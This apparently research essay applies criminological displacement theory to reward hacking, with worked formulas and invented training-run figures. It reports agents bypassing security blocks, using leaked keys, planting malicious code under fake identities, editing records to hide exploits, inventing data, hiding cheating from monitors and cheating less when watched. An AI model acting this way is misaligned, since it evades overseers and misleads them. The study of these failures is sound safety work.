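The estimate for other models is much less certain. These models had 3,873 thefts a year in the four states before the programme began, and the margin of error around the change is wide enough to include an increase of more than 119. All the prevented thefts could therefore have moved to them without the study detecting it, which is another example of Pease's problem.

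Secrecy probably explains much of the contrast between the two countries, although they also differed in policing and in the market for stolen cars. The second year in Mexico supports this explanation. Owners then had to pay to keep the service, and only 60 percent did. Thieves could recognise the model but could not tell who had paid, and theft risk was still 44 percent lower, compared with 51 percent lower in the first year.

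### Criminology applied to AI incidents

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, November 2026) applies theories of this kind to 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules or crossed boundaries. The incidents became public between February and September 2026, and most occurred at OpenAI or Anthropic or in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the agents' behaviour deviant rather than criminal because crime implies intent.

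They identify three sequences that resemble displacement. In one, OpenAI's agents had turned an internal software repository into a message board. The repository broke down on July 4, and OpenAI erased the board when it rebuilt the service. Four days later, agents had set the board up again, and some of those using it went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another, an agent in a British government test used fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In the third, an agent was gathering public data from an Australian health agency. After a security service blocked the download, the agent took the same file from a server the agency used for testing.

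Only the Australian case closely matches the definition of displacement used here, because the agent took another route to the same goal after a block closed the first. The rebuilt message board was the old behaviour resuming after a reset that was not designed to prevent it. Editing the record concealed an exploit rather than replacing it with another. Another incident in the collection shows switching more fully, although no one had deliberately blocked anything. An OpenAI model that could not retrieve some earnings figures searched for leaked access keys, logged in with one, still failed to get the data, and then invented nine values.

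Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend "displacement accounting after every countermeasure" because they consider displacement predictable. That claim goes further than the evidence from crime prevention, where most evaluations that looked for a particular form of displacement did not find it. A developer still has reason to count the other exploits after blocking one, because nobody can say in advance whether their use will rise or fall.

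We cannot estimate how often displacement happens from the 18 incidents, because each entered the collection only after someone noticed a departure and disclosed it. An agent that met a block and stopped would rarely appear. Only the British test has a known total number of runs. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with internet access and some safeguards deliberately set to allow such actions. Lemieux and Abouzeid present their work as a check on whether the theories are plausible, not as a causal test. They acknowledge that reward hacking explains several of the incidents at least as well as the criminological theory they prefer.

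Lemieux and Abouzeid also draw on restrictive deterrence, the idea that some offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend rather than stopping. One of their sources is Bruce Jacobs's 1996 study of how crack dealers tried to identify undercover police. The AI parallel comes from experiments by Bowen Baker and co-authors (2025), who penalised models whose written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The models learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat. In both cases, punishing the visible sign of misconduct can remove that sign without stopping the misconduct, though Lemieux and Abouzeid do not claim that dealers and models change for the same reason.

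### Where a trained policy differs from an offender

A blocked offender can go home or earn money legally, but a policy in training can't turn to something else, because the training program gives it one task after another and scores every rollout. It can fail a task without cheating, but failure usually gets no reward, so training favours any rollout in which another exploit works. In this respect it is more like a career criminal than a casual shoplifter. Some agents in the 2026 incidents kept going for 10 to 34 hours.

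Doing the task is the policy's equivalent of a legal income, so the task's difficulty matters. If the policy can often fix the bug, it can get reward honestly, but if it never can, exploits are its only source of reward. The OpenAI message board fits this pattern but does not prove it. The agents' benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93 percent of the discussion concerned those 198. An approved way to report an impossible task would give the policy another alternative to exploits.

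A policy is more limited to familiar methods than a burglar is, because a burglar can hear about a new one from a friend. Training reinforces only what appears in the rollouts. If a policy would try an exploit once in a million attempts, a run of 100,000 rollouts will probably never reward it, even if the exploit looks obvious to a programmer. Language models are less restricted than this suggests, because they have read about many forms of cheating and can work out others. The model that Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained was an extreme case, because it started out with 14 exploits.

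Once a policy finds another exploit, that exploit may be a closer substitute for the blocked one than another crime would be for a thief. A thief cares about cash, danger, effort and excitement, and few crimes match on all of them. Training responds to the proxy reward, along with any KL penalty. Changing the tests and hardcoding the answers look very different to a developer, but if both earn a reward of 1, training favors one only if the policy tries it more often or succeeds with it more reliably. Cases like household gas, where the alternatives lacked what made the original method easy, should therefore be less common among exploits of the same grader.

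Of the reasons blocked offenders stop, deterrence carries over least well to AI training. Gonzalez-Navarro cites Ayres and Levitt's estimate that putting trackers in 2 percent of cars reduced theft by 60 percent, because thieves feared that any car might have one. Training depends on the rewards actually given, so the threat of inspection adds little. Suppose a developer inspects a random 2 percent of rollouts and withholds the reward from any hack found. An exploit that used to earn a reward of 1 now earns 0.98 on average, so training reinforces it almost as strongly as before. To reduce the average to zero, the developer would have to give each detected hack a reward of −49.

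This may be less true of models that can reason about their situation. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that one Claude model more readily admitted possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. They also report that a Gemini model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 12 of 20 runs. Such a model might behave differently when it suspects monitoring, which would be closer to deterrence, but the researchers consider the direction of the effect unclear.

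A discouraged burglar may decide that an entire estate is no longer worth the trouble. This has only a loose counterpart in AI training. A policy makes no such general judgement about effort, but training changes many behaviours at once, so making one exploit less likely can make a related exploit less likely too, though it can also leave the related exploit unaffected.

When an exploit is blocked in training, the criminologists' conditions correspond to three factors. The first is the pressure to switch, which depends on how much more reward the remaining exploits bring than honest work and how far training lets the policy move towards them. The second is whether the policy ever tries an alternative exploit that works. The third is whether training against one exploit also changes the probability of the others. A ban on altering tests should cause the most displacement when the bugs are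 too hard for the agent to fix, it already hardcodes answers occasionally, and the ban doesn't make hardcoding rarer.

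## How to count displaced and prevented exploits

Testing that prediction requires counting how many uses of the targeted exploit the block prevented and how many uses of other exploits it added. Criminologists have a standard way of comparing the two counts.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which Guerette and Bowers later applied to 13 studies. It uses crime counts from three areas. The target area, A, receives the intervention. The buffer area, B, is the catchment area around it. The control area, C, shows the general trend in crime. With 0 for the period before the intervention and 1 for the period during or after it, the formula is

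$$\mathrm{WDQ}=\frac{B_1/C_1-B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1-A_0/C_0}$$

The denominator is the "success measure", which is negative if crime in the target area fell relative to the control area. The numerator is positive if crime in the buffer rose relative to the control area. Multiplying both by $C_1$ makes the formula easier to understand:

$$\mathrm{WDQ}=\frac{B_1-B_0\,(C_1/C_0)}{A_1-A_0\,(C_1/C_0)}$$

Each part is now an area's actual count minus the count it would have had if it had followed the control area's trend.

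Suppose burglaries fall from 200 to 120 in an area with extra patrols, rise from 100 to 105 in the surrounding streets, and fall from 1,000 to 900 in a control area. At the control area's rate of decline, the patrolled area would have had 180 burglaries without the patrols, and the surrounding streets 90. So the patrols reduced burglaries by 60 in the patrolled area and displaced 15 to the surrounding streets, although the raw count there rose by only 5. The quotient is 15 divided by −60, or −0.25.

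*Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011) reprints Bowers and Johnson's guide to the values. The displacement ratio used here has the opposite sign, so a positive number means displacement.

| WDQ | Displacement ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Below −1 | Diffusion greater than the direct effect |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | Diffusion smaller than the direct effect |
| 0 | 0 | Neither displacement nor diffusion |
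| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | Displacement smaller than the direct effect |
| Near −1 | Near 1 | No net benefit |
| Below −1 | Above 1 | Worse than doing nothing |

These meanings apply only if the intervention worked in the target area. If crime rose in both the target area and the buffer, the numerator and denominator would both be positive, and the quotient would wrongly suggest a diffusion of benefits. An analyst should therefore check the success measure first. A positive value means the response was not effective, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*.

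The quotient also leaves out scale, so a value of −0.25 could describe 15 displaced burglaries or 1,500. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, notes that Bowers and Johnson designed it to identify possible displacement or diffusion, not to measure the absolute size of either. A companion figure, the total net effect, adds the changes in the two areas. In the burglary example it is 60 − 15, or 45 burglaries prevented.

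### From streets to training runs

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* says that analysts can use these formulas for any form of displacement if they choose suitable areas and keep the comparison free of contamination. In training, the targeted exploit corresponds to the target area, and the untargeted exploits correspond to the surrounding streets. The control is a second training run from the same saved copy of the model, with the same tasks and settings but no block.

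In burglary studies, a control area is a different place with its own burglars, and researchers must use its trend to estimate what would have happened in both the target area and the buffer. A control run instead gives a separate count for every exploit.

In this invented example, the developer blocks exploit A in one run and leaves the other alone. The figures are uses per 1,000 rollouts.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
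|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with the block | 300 | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| Control run | 300 | 330 | 40 | 50 |

A developer who looked only at the blocked run would count 270 uses of A prevented and 80 uses of B added, a ratio of 0.30. But both exploits became more common in the control run, so the right comparison is between the two "after" figures for each exploit:

$$\text{displacement ratio}=\frac{120-50}{330-30}=\frac{70}{300}\approx 0.23$$

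Per 1,000 rollouts, the block prevented 300 uses of exploit A and added 70 uses of exploit B. Total hacking was 380 uses without the block and 150 with it, a net reduction of 230.

The original quotient gives −0.25 for the same data if C is all the hacks in the control run. The result differs slightly because the quotient assumes that A and B would both have grown by 12 percent without the block, whereas in the control run A grew by 10 percent and B by 25 percent.

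Deciding which exploits to include in B is like deciding where to draw the buffer. Ratcliffe and Breen warn that a buffer that is too large may extend past a river or busy road that offenders seldom cross, and so include crimes unrelated to displacement. A long list of exploits likewise adds random variation, but a short one may omit the exploit that replaces the blocked one. Cahill calculated the quotient for two rings around public housing sites during and after their redevelopment. In Washington, D.C., the results indicated diffusion and were similar across areas and periods. In Milwaukee they were mixed, and some indicated displacement. A developer could calculate the ratio for both a narrow list of exploits and a broad one.

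A monitor should record every exploit in each rollout. If it gives each rollout only one label, a rollout in which the agent both edits the tests and hardcodes the answers may count only as test editing. When a block stops the test editing, the hardcoding appears in the records for the first time and looks like displacement, even though the agent was doing it all along.

### When the substitute is worse

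So far, one use of A has counted the same as one use of B. Criminologists call displacement benign if the displaced crime does less harm than the original, and malign if it makes matters worse. For example, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* describes a shift from robbery to petty theft as benign.

If each use of B is five times as bad as a use of A, the block prevents 300 units of harm and adds 5 × 70 = 350. Total harm rises from 580 units in the control run to 630 in the blocked run, even though the number of hacks falls by more than half. The block breaks even when B is 300/70, or about 4.3, times as bad as A.

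Any such weight is a judgement. A reviewer can usually find an altered test file and restore it, whereas an agent that uses a leaked password to get the answers may put other systems at risk. People could reasonably disagree about whether the second exploit is five or fifty times as bad as the first. If developers publish the unweighted counts and the break-even weight, readers can apply their own weights.

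### What detectors miss

The example also assumes that the developer's detector finds every hack. Developers often build a detector from examples of the exploit they want to block, so it may find more uses of A than of B. If it finds a share $r_A$ of the uses of A and a share $r_B$ of the uses of B, then

$$\text{measured ratio}=\text{true ratio}\times\frac{r_B}{r_A}$$

With shares of 90 and 45 percent, the measured ratio would be 0.12, half the true value. If the detector cannot recognise B at all, the measured ratio is zero and the block appears to displace no exploits to B.

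A developer who finds a new exploit in the blocked run should also search the control run's stored rollouts for it. Otherwise, an exploit that was equally common in both runs would look like a result of the block. If the block penalises whatever a detector flags, the developer also needs a separate detector to count exploits, because training may favour hacks that the original detector misses.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes an outside test of Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from Anthropic. In some rollouts that automated graders had marked as cheating, the model had misdescribed its own work, giving numbers slightly different from the ones in its code. On a first reading, the cheating marks had looked like errors by the graders.

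### Counting hacks that nobody has named

A developer can estimate total hacking without identifying any exploit by comparing the proxy reward with an independent measure of the true reward, such as hidden tests or human review. A successful hack earns the proxy reward without accomplishing the task, so rollouts that pass the proxy but fail the independent measure should include most successful hacks, whatever method the agent used. Countdown-Code, a research environment built on arithmetic puzzles, provides both rewards. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) treats reward hacking and unreliable benchmarks as related problems in which optimisation can expose a mismatch between a proxy and its target.

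To continue the example, suppose that every use of A or B earned a reward and that no rollout contained both. In the control run, 790 of 1,000 rollouts passed the visible tests, and 400 of those did the task. The other 390 passed without doing it, and A and B account for 380 of them. In the blocked run, 640 passed and 430 of those did the task. That leaves 210, of which A and B account for 150. The number unaccounted for rose from 10 to 60, so the block may have added 50 unidentified hacks. Including them would raise the displacement ratio from 0.23 to 0.40.

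The developer should compare the two rewards rollout by rollout instead of subtracting one average from the other. If the visible tests wrongly rejected 50 correct repairs, those errors would cancel out 50 hacks in the averages.

Some hacks don't appear in the gap between visible and hidden test results. When an agent copies a published repair, the code works and passes both sets of tests. A failed attempt to cheat earns no proxy reward, so it doesn't widen the gap. The hidden tests may also share a weakness with the visible ones, particularly if the same person wrote both, and a hack that exploits it will pass both.

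The gap can also be too large, because a genuine but faulty repair sometimes passes weak tests. A control run corrects for this only if such repairs are equally common in both runs. They may be more common in the blocked run, where the agent attempts more genuine repairs, so some of the 50 additional cases might not be hacks.

Human review is also imprecise because people can check only a sample. If they check 200 randomly chosen rollouts from the blocked run, the estimate of 210 per 1,000 has a margin of error of about 56, so they could easily miss an increase of 50.

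### Repeating and extending the runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, may end up with different exploits because the seed can affect the order of the tasks and the actions that the policy tries. A difference between one blocked run and one control run might therefore be due to chance rather than the block.

Suppose three control runs end with 20, 50 and 80 uses of B per 1,000 rollouts, and three blocked runs end with 90, 120 and 150. The averages are 50 and 120, as in the example. But a developer with one run of each kind could measure an increase of anywhere from 10 to 130 uses. Even with all six runs, the estimated increase of 70 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 68. Sampling more rollouts from each run would barely reduce that margin, because most of the variation is between runs.

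The runs also need to be long enough for rare substitutes to spread. A substitute took over quickly in the experiment by Lyu, Zhao and Qin, but their policy had already learned many exploits. If an exploit starts in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts and doubles in frequency every 20 training steps, then after 100 steps it will appear in about 3 of every 1,000 rollouts, and after 200 steps in about 100 of every 1,000. A developer who stopped counting at step 100 would probably conclude that the block had caused no displacement. Timing matters in crime studies too. Cahill found that the redevelopment in Milwaukee reduced crime more strongly later in the study period.

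### Hacking rates in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. Anthropic's recent cards divide reward hacking at least partly by setting. The November 2026 card, which Mowshowitz (2026) comments on in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers hacking during training separately from behaviour on impossible tasks. A model could use the same exploit in both settings, so this division doesn't separate one exploit from another.

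*Alignment Assessment (Part 1)*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. Monitoring flagged attempts to gain more access than the task allowed, for example by recovering hidden information, in about 0.2 percent of episodes.

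These figures show that the behaviours occurred and roughly how often Anthropic detected them. Showing displacement would also require figures from a matching run without the block. An overall rate can hide the fact that an exploit was absent early in training and common by the end.

Tests on impossible tasks offer a better comparison. Since no honest solution exists, any pass must be a hack, whichever exploit the model used. *Reward Hacking*, another summary of the April card, gives hacking rates on impossible coding problems with and without an anti-hacking prompt. The prompt reduced the rate from 37.5 to 20.0 percent for Mythos Preview and from 45.0 to 37.5 percent for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

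On impossible tasks that required using a computer through its graphical interface, the rate for Mythos Preview fell from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but the rate for Opus 4.6 rose from 24.0 to 31.6 percent. A displacement ratio above 1 would produce a rise like this, but chance could too. Only a count of each exploit, rather than the totals, would show whether the model had switched. Impossible tasks also can't show how often a model turns to honest work after a block, because honest work never succeeds on them.

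Comparing successive models is less informative, because they differ in much more than whether a developer blocked an exploit. The tests also change. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that a system card can be an authoritative source on how a developer ran its tests without being independent evidence of how safe a model is compared with others.

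Outside tests suggest why a single hacking rate is not enough. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. In the test that peralice described, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on tasks with a planted shortcut, compared with 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But it seemed to lie, overstate its results and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did. The post calls these results very tentative. They show no sign of displacement or diffusion, though comparing two different models could not establish either one.

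Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. On one of the tasks with a planted shortcut, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, linked a choice the model made to its awareness of testing in 43 percent of transcripts. The system card gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model avoids an exploit only when it suspects a test, the exploit could be common in ordinary use even if the system card reports a low rate.

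## How a policy shifts its behaviour when one exploit closes

The best-known argument for expecting displacement in AI systems is the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described it in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Suppose a system chooses a strategy because it scores best, and its programmers then penalise that strategy. The system may switch to a very similar one that narrowly avoids the penalty.

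In Yudkowsky's example, programmers build an AI system to make people happy. They notice that it plans to give people heroin, so they subtract 100 points for that. Later it plans to use cocaine, then to develop a drug they haven't penalised, then to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign for it. In between, the system behaves well, telling jokes and helping people take out the rubbish. Each patch seems to work until the system becomes capable enough to find a new exploit. If displacement follows this pattern, a developer who looks for it straight after a patch may not find it.

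Arbital lists three conditions for the problem. First, the system must search for strategies that meet some criterion, so that when one is blocked, a similar one can still meet it. Second, the range of strategies must be too rich for anyone to list everything similar to the blocked one. A ban on one drug leaves many others, for example, while noughts and crosses has no substitute for the centre square. Third, the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Chess doesn't meet this condition, because a program can recognise checkmate and nobody has to forbid bad moves one at a time.

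A coding agent in training clearly meets the first two conditions, because training selects for passing tests and there are many ways to pass them. How far it meets the third depends on how closely the tests check what the developer wants, since closer checks leave fewer ways to pass without doing the task.

In the comments on the entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of this reasoning but doubted its practical importance. He thought people were unlikely to build a system to maximise something and then rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that approach looked "totally doomed." But developers do something similar when they train an agent on test results and then penalise each kind of tampering they find.

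### Treating a patch as information

Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that a system could learn more from a patch than its literal content. In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses one point per turn. Its designers subtract 100 points for running over a baby. The robot then avoids the baby but drives over some vases, which the designers also valued.

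Armstrong would have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people don't want crushed. From a few labelled objects, the robot might estimate that one unfamiliar object in six matters, and that each of these matters a tenth as much as a baby. On the best route, it then loses 9 points for turns and about 3.3 for expected damage, so it takes account of objects nobody has mentioned.

The robot could also correct for its designers' overconfidence. Suppose they first say that one object in twelve matters, then revise this to one in nine, and then to one in six. They stop there, although in hindsight they would say one in three. A robot that noticed the pattern could go straight to one in three.

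Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how a system could discover a harm that its designers had ruled out with complete certainty. He also worried that a system pursuing a permanently vague version of human values might waste enormous resources and resist correction. Armstrong conceded that the general proposal was "aspirational" and said its main point was that the problem is avoidable in some circumstances.

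If a patch worked as Armstrong hopes, blocking one exploit would also reduce others, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no step designed to produce this effect. When a block removes the reward for altering tests, the training algorithm receives a lower score for those rollouts but no explanation of what was wrong with them.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

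The KL penalty makes it possible to work out what a block would do if strategies did not influence one another. With the penalty and its coefficient β written out in full, the best policy for a single prompt solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) expresses this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which enforces the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Differentiating with respect to each π(y) gives

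$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all responses into a constant Z, gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\;e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Each response therefore has a weight equal to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), and its final probability is its share of the total weight. The same formula holds for a whole strategy, such as altering the tests, if every response that uses the strategy earns the same reward. A lower β means more optimisation pressure because it magnifies differences in reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the formula without calculus and traces it through statistical physics and control theory to language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

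### An illustration with two exploits

In this invented example, a policy initially works honestly with probability 0.989, uses exploit A with probability 0.01, and uses exploit B with probability 0.001. Honest work earns a mean reward of 0.4 because many honest attempts fail, while both exploits always earn 1. The developer then closes A, which sets its reward to 0.

At β = 0.1, honest work has a weight of 0.989 × e⁴, or about 54.0. Exploit A has a weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220.3, and B has a tenth of that, 22.0. The total is 296.3, so A makes up 74.3 percent of the trained policy's rollouts and B 7.4 percent. Closing A reduces its weight to 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged. The total drops to 76.0, and B's share rises to 29.0 percent. The block prevents 74.3 uses of A per 100 rollouts and adds 21.5 uses of B, so the displacement ratio is 0.29.

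| β | Honest, before → after | A, before → after | B, before → after | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81.7% → 97.9% | 16.6% → 0.1% | 1.7% → 2.0% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 18.2% → 71.0% | 74.3% → 0.0% | 7.4% → 29.0% | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.1% → 0.6% | 90.9% → 0.0% | 9.1% → 99.4% | 0.99 |

Blocking the same exploit almost solves the problem in the first row and achieves almost nothing in the last. The change is abrupt because β appears in an exponent. Honest work starts out 989 times as common as B. B's extra reward of 0.6 multiplies its weight relative to honest work by about 20 at β = 0.2, about 400 at β = 0.1 and more than 160,000 at β = 0.05. The two are equally common at a β of about 0.087.

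Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. When the best strategy earns enough more reward than the second best, relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. A fixed KL penalty therefore cannot always prevent one strategy from dominating, whether that strategy is honest or not.

### The rule for a complete block

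When a block removes A entirely, the displacement ratio follows from the old shares alone. Call the shares before the block $a$, $b$ and $h$, for A, B and honest work. Removing A leaves the other two weights unchanged, so both shares grow by the same factor, and B's new share is $b/(1-a)$. The ratio is

$$\frac{\dfrac{b}{1-a}-b}{a}=\frac{b}{1-a}=\frac{b}{b+h}$$

That is B's old share divided by the old share of everything except A. At β = 0.1 it gives 7.4/25.7, or 0.29, as before. If there are several other exploits, $b$ is their combined share.

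The displacement ratio depends only on how B compares with honest work, since exploit A does not appear in the last version of the formula. The ratio is therefore the same whether A was popular or rare, although blocking a popular exploit adds more uses of B in total because it prevents more uses of A.

Displacement therefore falls as the agent gets better at honest work. If its mean reward for honest work rose from 0.4 to 0.7, the ratio at β = 0.1 would fall from 0.29 to 0.02. Improving the agent's skill before closing an exploit, for example by training it on easier tasks first, should have this effect, provided the extra skill doesn't also make B more rewarding.

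"Nearest" also means something different in the formula than in Yudkowsky's argument, where the substitute tends to resemble the blocked strategy. In the formula, B becomes more likely because it has a high reward and the reference policy already used it occasionally, whether or not it resembles A. An exploit that looks nothing like A could replace it if the reference policy used that exploit more often than the obvious variants of A.

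### What an average reward hides

The example assumes that training can change how often the agent works honestly but cannot improve its success rate when it does. The average reward of 0.4 could also come from an agent that always succeeds on 40 percent of the tasks and never succeeds on the rest. Because the KL penalty applies to each prompt separately, the policy can behave differently on each kind of task. Cheating earns no more than honest work on the easy tasks. On the impossible ones, honest work earns nothing, so B replaces A almost completely. The overall ratio at β = 0.1 is then 0.95 instead of 0.29.

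The result reverses if 40 percent of honest attempts at every task succeed and training can identify the successful ones. Correct repairs then earn the same reward as B and start out about 400 times as common, so the ratio is about 0.003. A developer can tell these cases apart from the pass rate on each task, but not from the average alone.

The rule's prediction can be compared with a measured result. In the invented training runs from the discussion of measurement, the control run ended with 330 uses of A and 50 of B per 1,000 rollouts. If each rollout used at most one exploit, the rule would predict a ratio of 50/670, or about 0.07, but the measured ratio was 0.23. One possible reason for the gap is that A and B both occur mainly on tasks the agent cannot do, so B is a more common alternative on the tasks where A used to occur.

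### Where the simple model fails

Under the rule, the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. Independent strategies can produce displacement but never diffusion, because B's weight stays the same while the total shrinks. If B becomes less common after a complete block on A, something must have linked the two, such as shared parts of the network that training weakened together.

The upper limit can fail too, because blocking one exploit may create new ones. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. Its fleets could replace damaged warships with undamaged ones held back as fuel tenders. The organisers changed the rules to slow this manoeuvre, but by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one new exploit, a damaged ship would sink itself so it would not slow the rest of the fleet.

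The formula describes the best possible policy for an objective, but not how training reaches it. That optimum depends only on the reference policy and the rewards, so it is the same whether the developer closes A before training or halfway through. In practice, the timing could matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues prove that, under conditions matching common settings, several widely used training algorithms gradually concentrate almost all probability on one strategy. In their experiments on mathematics and coding, other ways of solving a problem became increasingly hard for the model to reach.

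A policy that has used exploit A for a long time may have almost stopped trying both exploit B and honest work. Blocking A would then leave it with very few rewarded rollouts of any kind, and what it learned next would depend on which alternative happened to turn up first. Even if the policy still tried B at its starting probability, a batch of 1,000 rollouts would contain B only about once, and the formula assumes that training finds it.

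### Competing and complementary tasks

An older economic model allows both displacement and diffusion. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. They discuss the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to concentrate on the tested skills. Some teachers might also exploit the measure directly, as one in South Carolina did in 1989 by giving students the answers to a statewide test.

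In a simple version with two tasks, the worker puts in efforts $t_1$ and $t_2$, receives pay for each, and bears a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. The worker increases each effort until a little more would cost as much as it pays. Write $C_{12}$ for the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and $C_{22}$ for the amount by which extra effort on the second task raises its own marginal cost. If the employer slightly reduces the pay for task 1, Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations imply that

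$$\frac{\text{increase in } t_2}{\text{decrease in } t_1}=\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

This is a displacement ratio. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, $C_{12}$ is positive and effort moves to the second task. If the worker minds only total effort, all the effort taken off the first task moves to the second and the ratio is 1. But if doing one task makes the other easier, the tasks are what economists call complements. $C_{12}$ is then negative, and cutting the pay for one reduces effort on both. Learning where the grading files are might help a coding agent with more than one exploit, which would make those exploits complements.

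Holmstrom and Milgrom's model assumes a worker who knows the pay for each of two tasks, has stable costs and already does some of each task. A policy in training has no comparable cost of effort. The KL penalty has a similar role, but by itself it makes strategies compete, because their probabilities must sum to one. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that whether lower pay for one task raises or lowers effort on the other depends on how the tasks are related, but they leave open how any two exploits are related.

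Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that an employer can encourage a task either by paying for it or by restricting the alternatives. Restrictions matter most when the main work is hard to measure and reward, so a salesperson on commission can have more freedom during working hours than an official on a fixed salary. Similarly, B is more dangerous in the KL example when honest work earns little reward. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI, where a designer can see exactly how the performance measure works.

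### Leaving things out of the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that indefinitely optimises a proxy covering only some of the attributes people value. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. In one example, a recommendation system can affect advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the designers include in the proxy, total value eventually falls below its starting level.

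Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push people's welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. Changing the world too far in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough to cause serious harm. The robot gains by taking resources from the omitted attributes.

If a developer patches the proxy by adding a missing attribute, the theorem still applies to the new proxy as long as another sufficiently important attribute is missing. This is close to a formal version of the nearest unblocked strategy. The model represents losses as neglected attributes rather than as exploits that can be counted, so the theorem gives no displacement ratio. It also assumes unlimited optimisation, whereas a training run ends and a KL penalty constrains it.

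Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more optimistic about a proxy that people keep updating. In the worst case, a robot could destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if the robot never wastes resources in this way, each update can bring an improvement, as long as the designers choose the attributes that matter most at that moment and revise the proxy before the robot has changed the world too much. Patching can therefore work if the designers know what they are about to lose and react quickly enough, but a developer who discovers a new exploit only after it has taken over a training run meets neither condition.

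### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether an imperfect proxy can ever be completely safe to optimise. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot's owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each room equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally is not hackable, because it never reverses the owner's preferences even though it ignores the kitchen.

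Such safe simplifications mostly disappear once policies can mix actions in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues show that if a set contains some policy and all policies that differ from it only slightly, a proxy is unhackable on that set only if it ranks all the policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because that set also contains some policy and all its slight variations.

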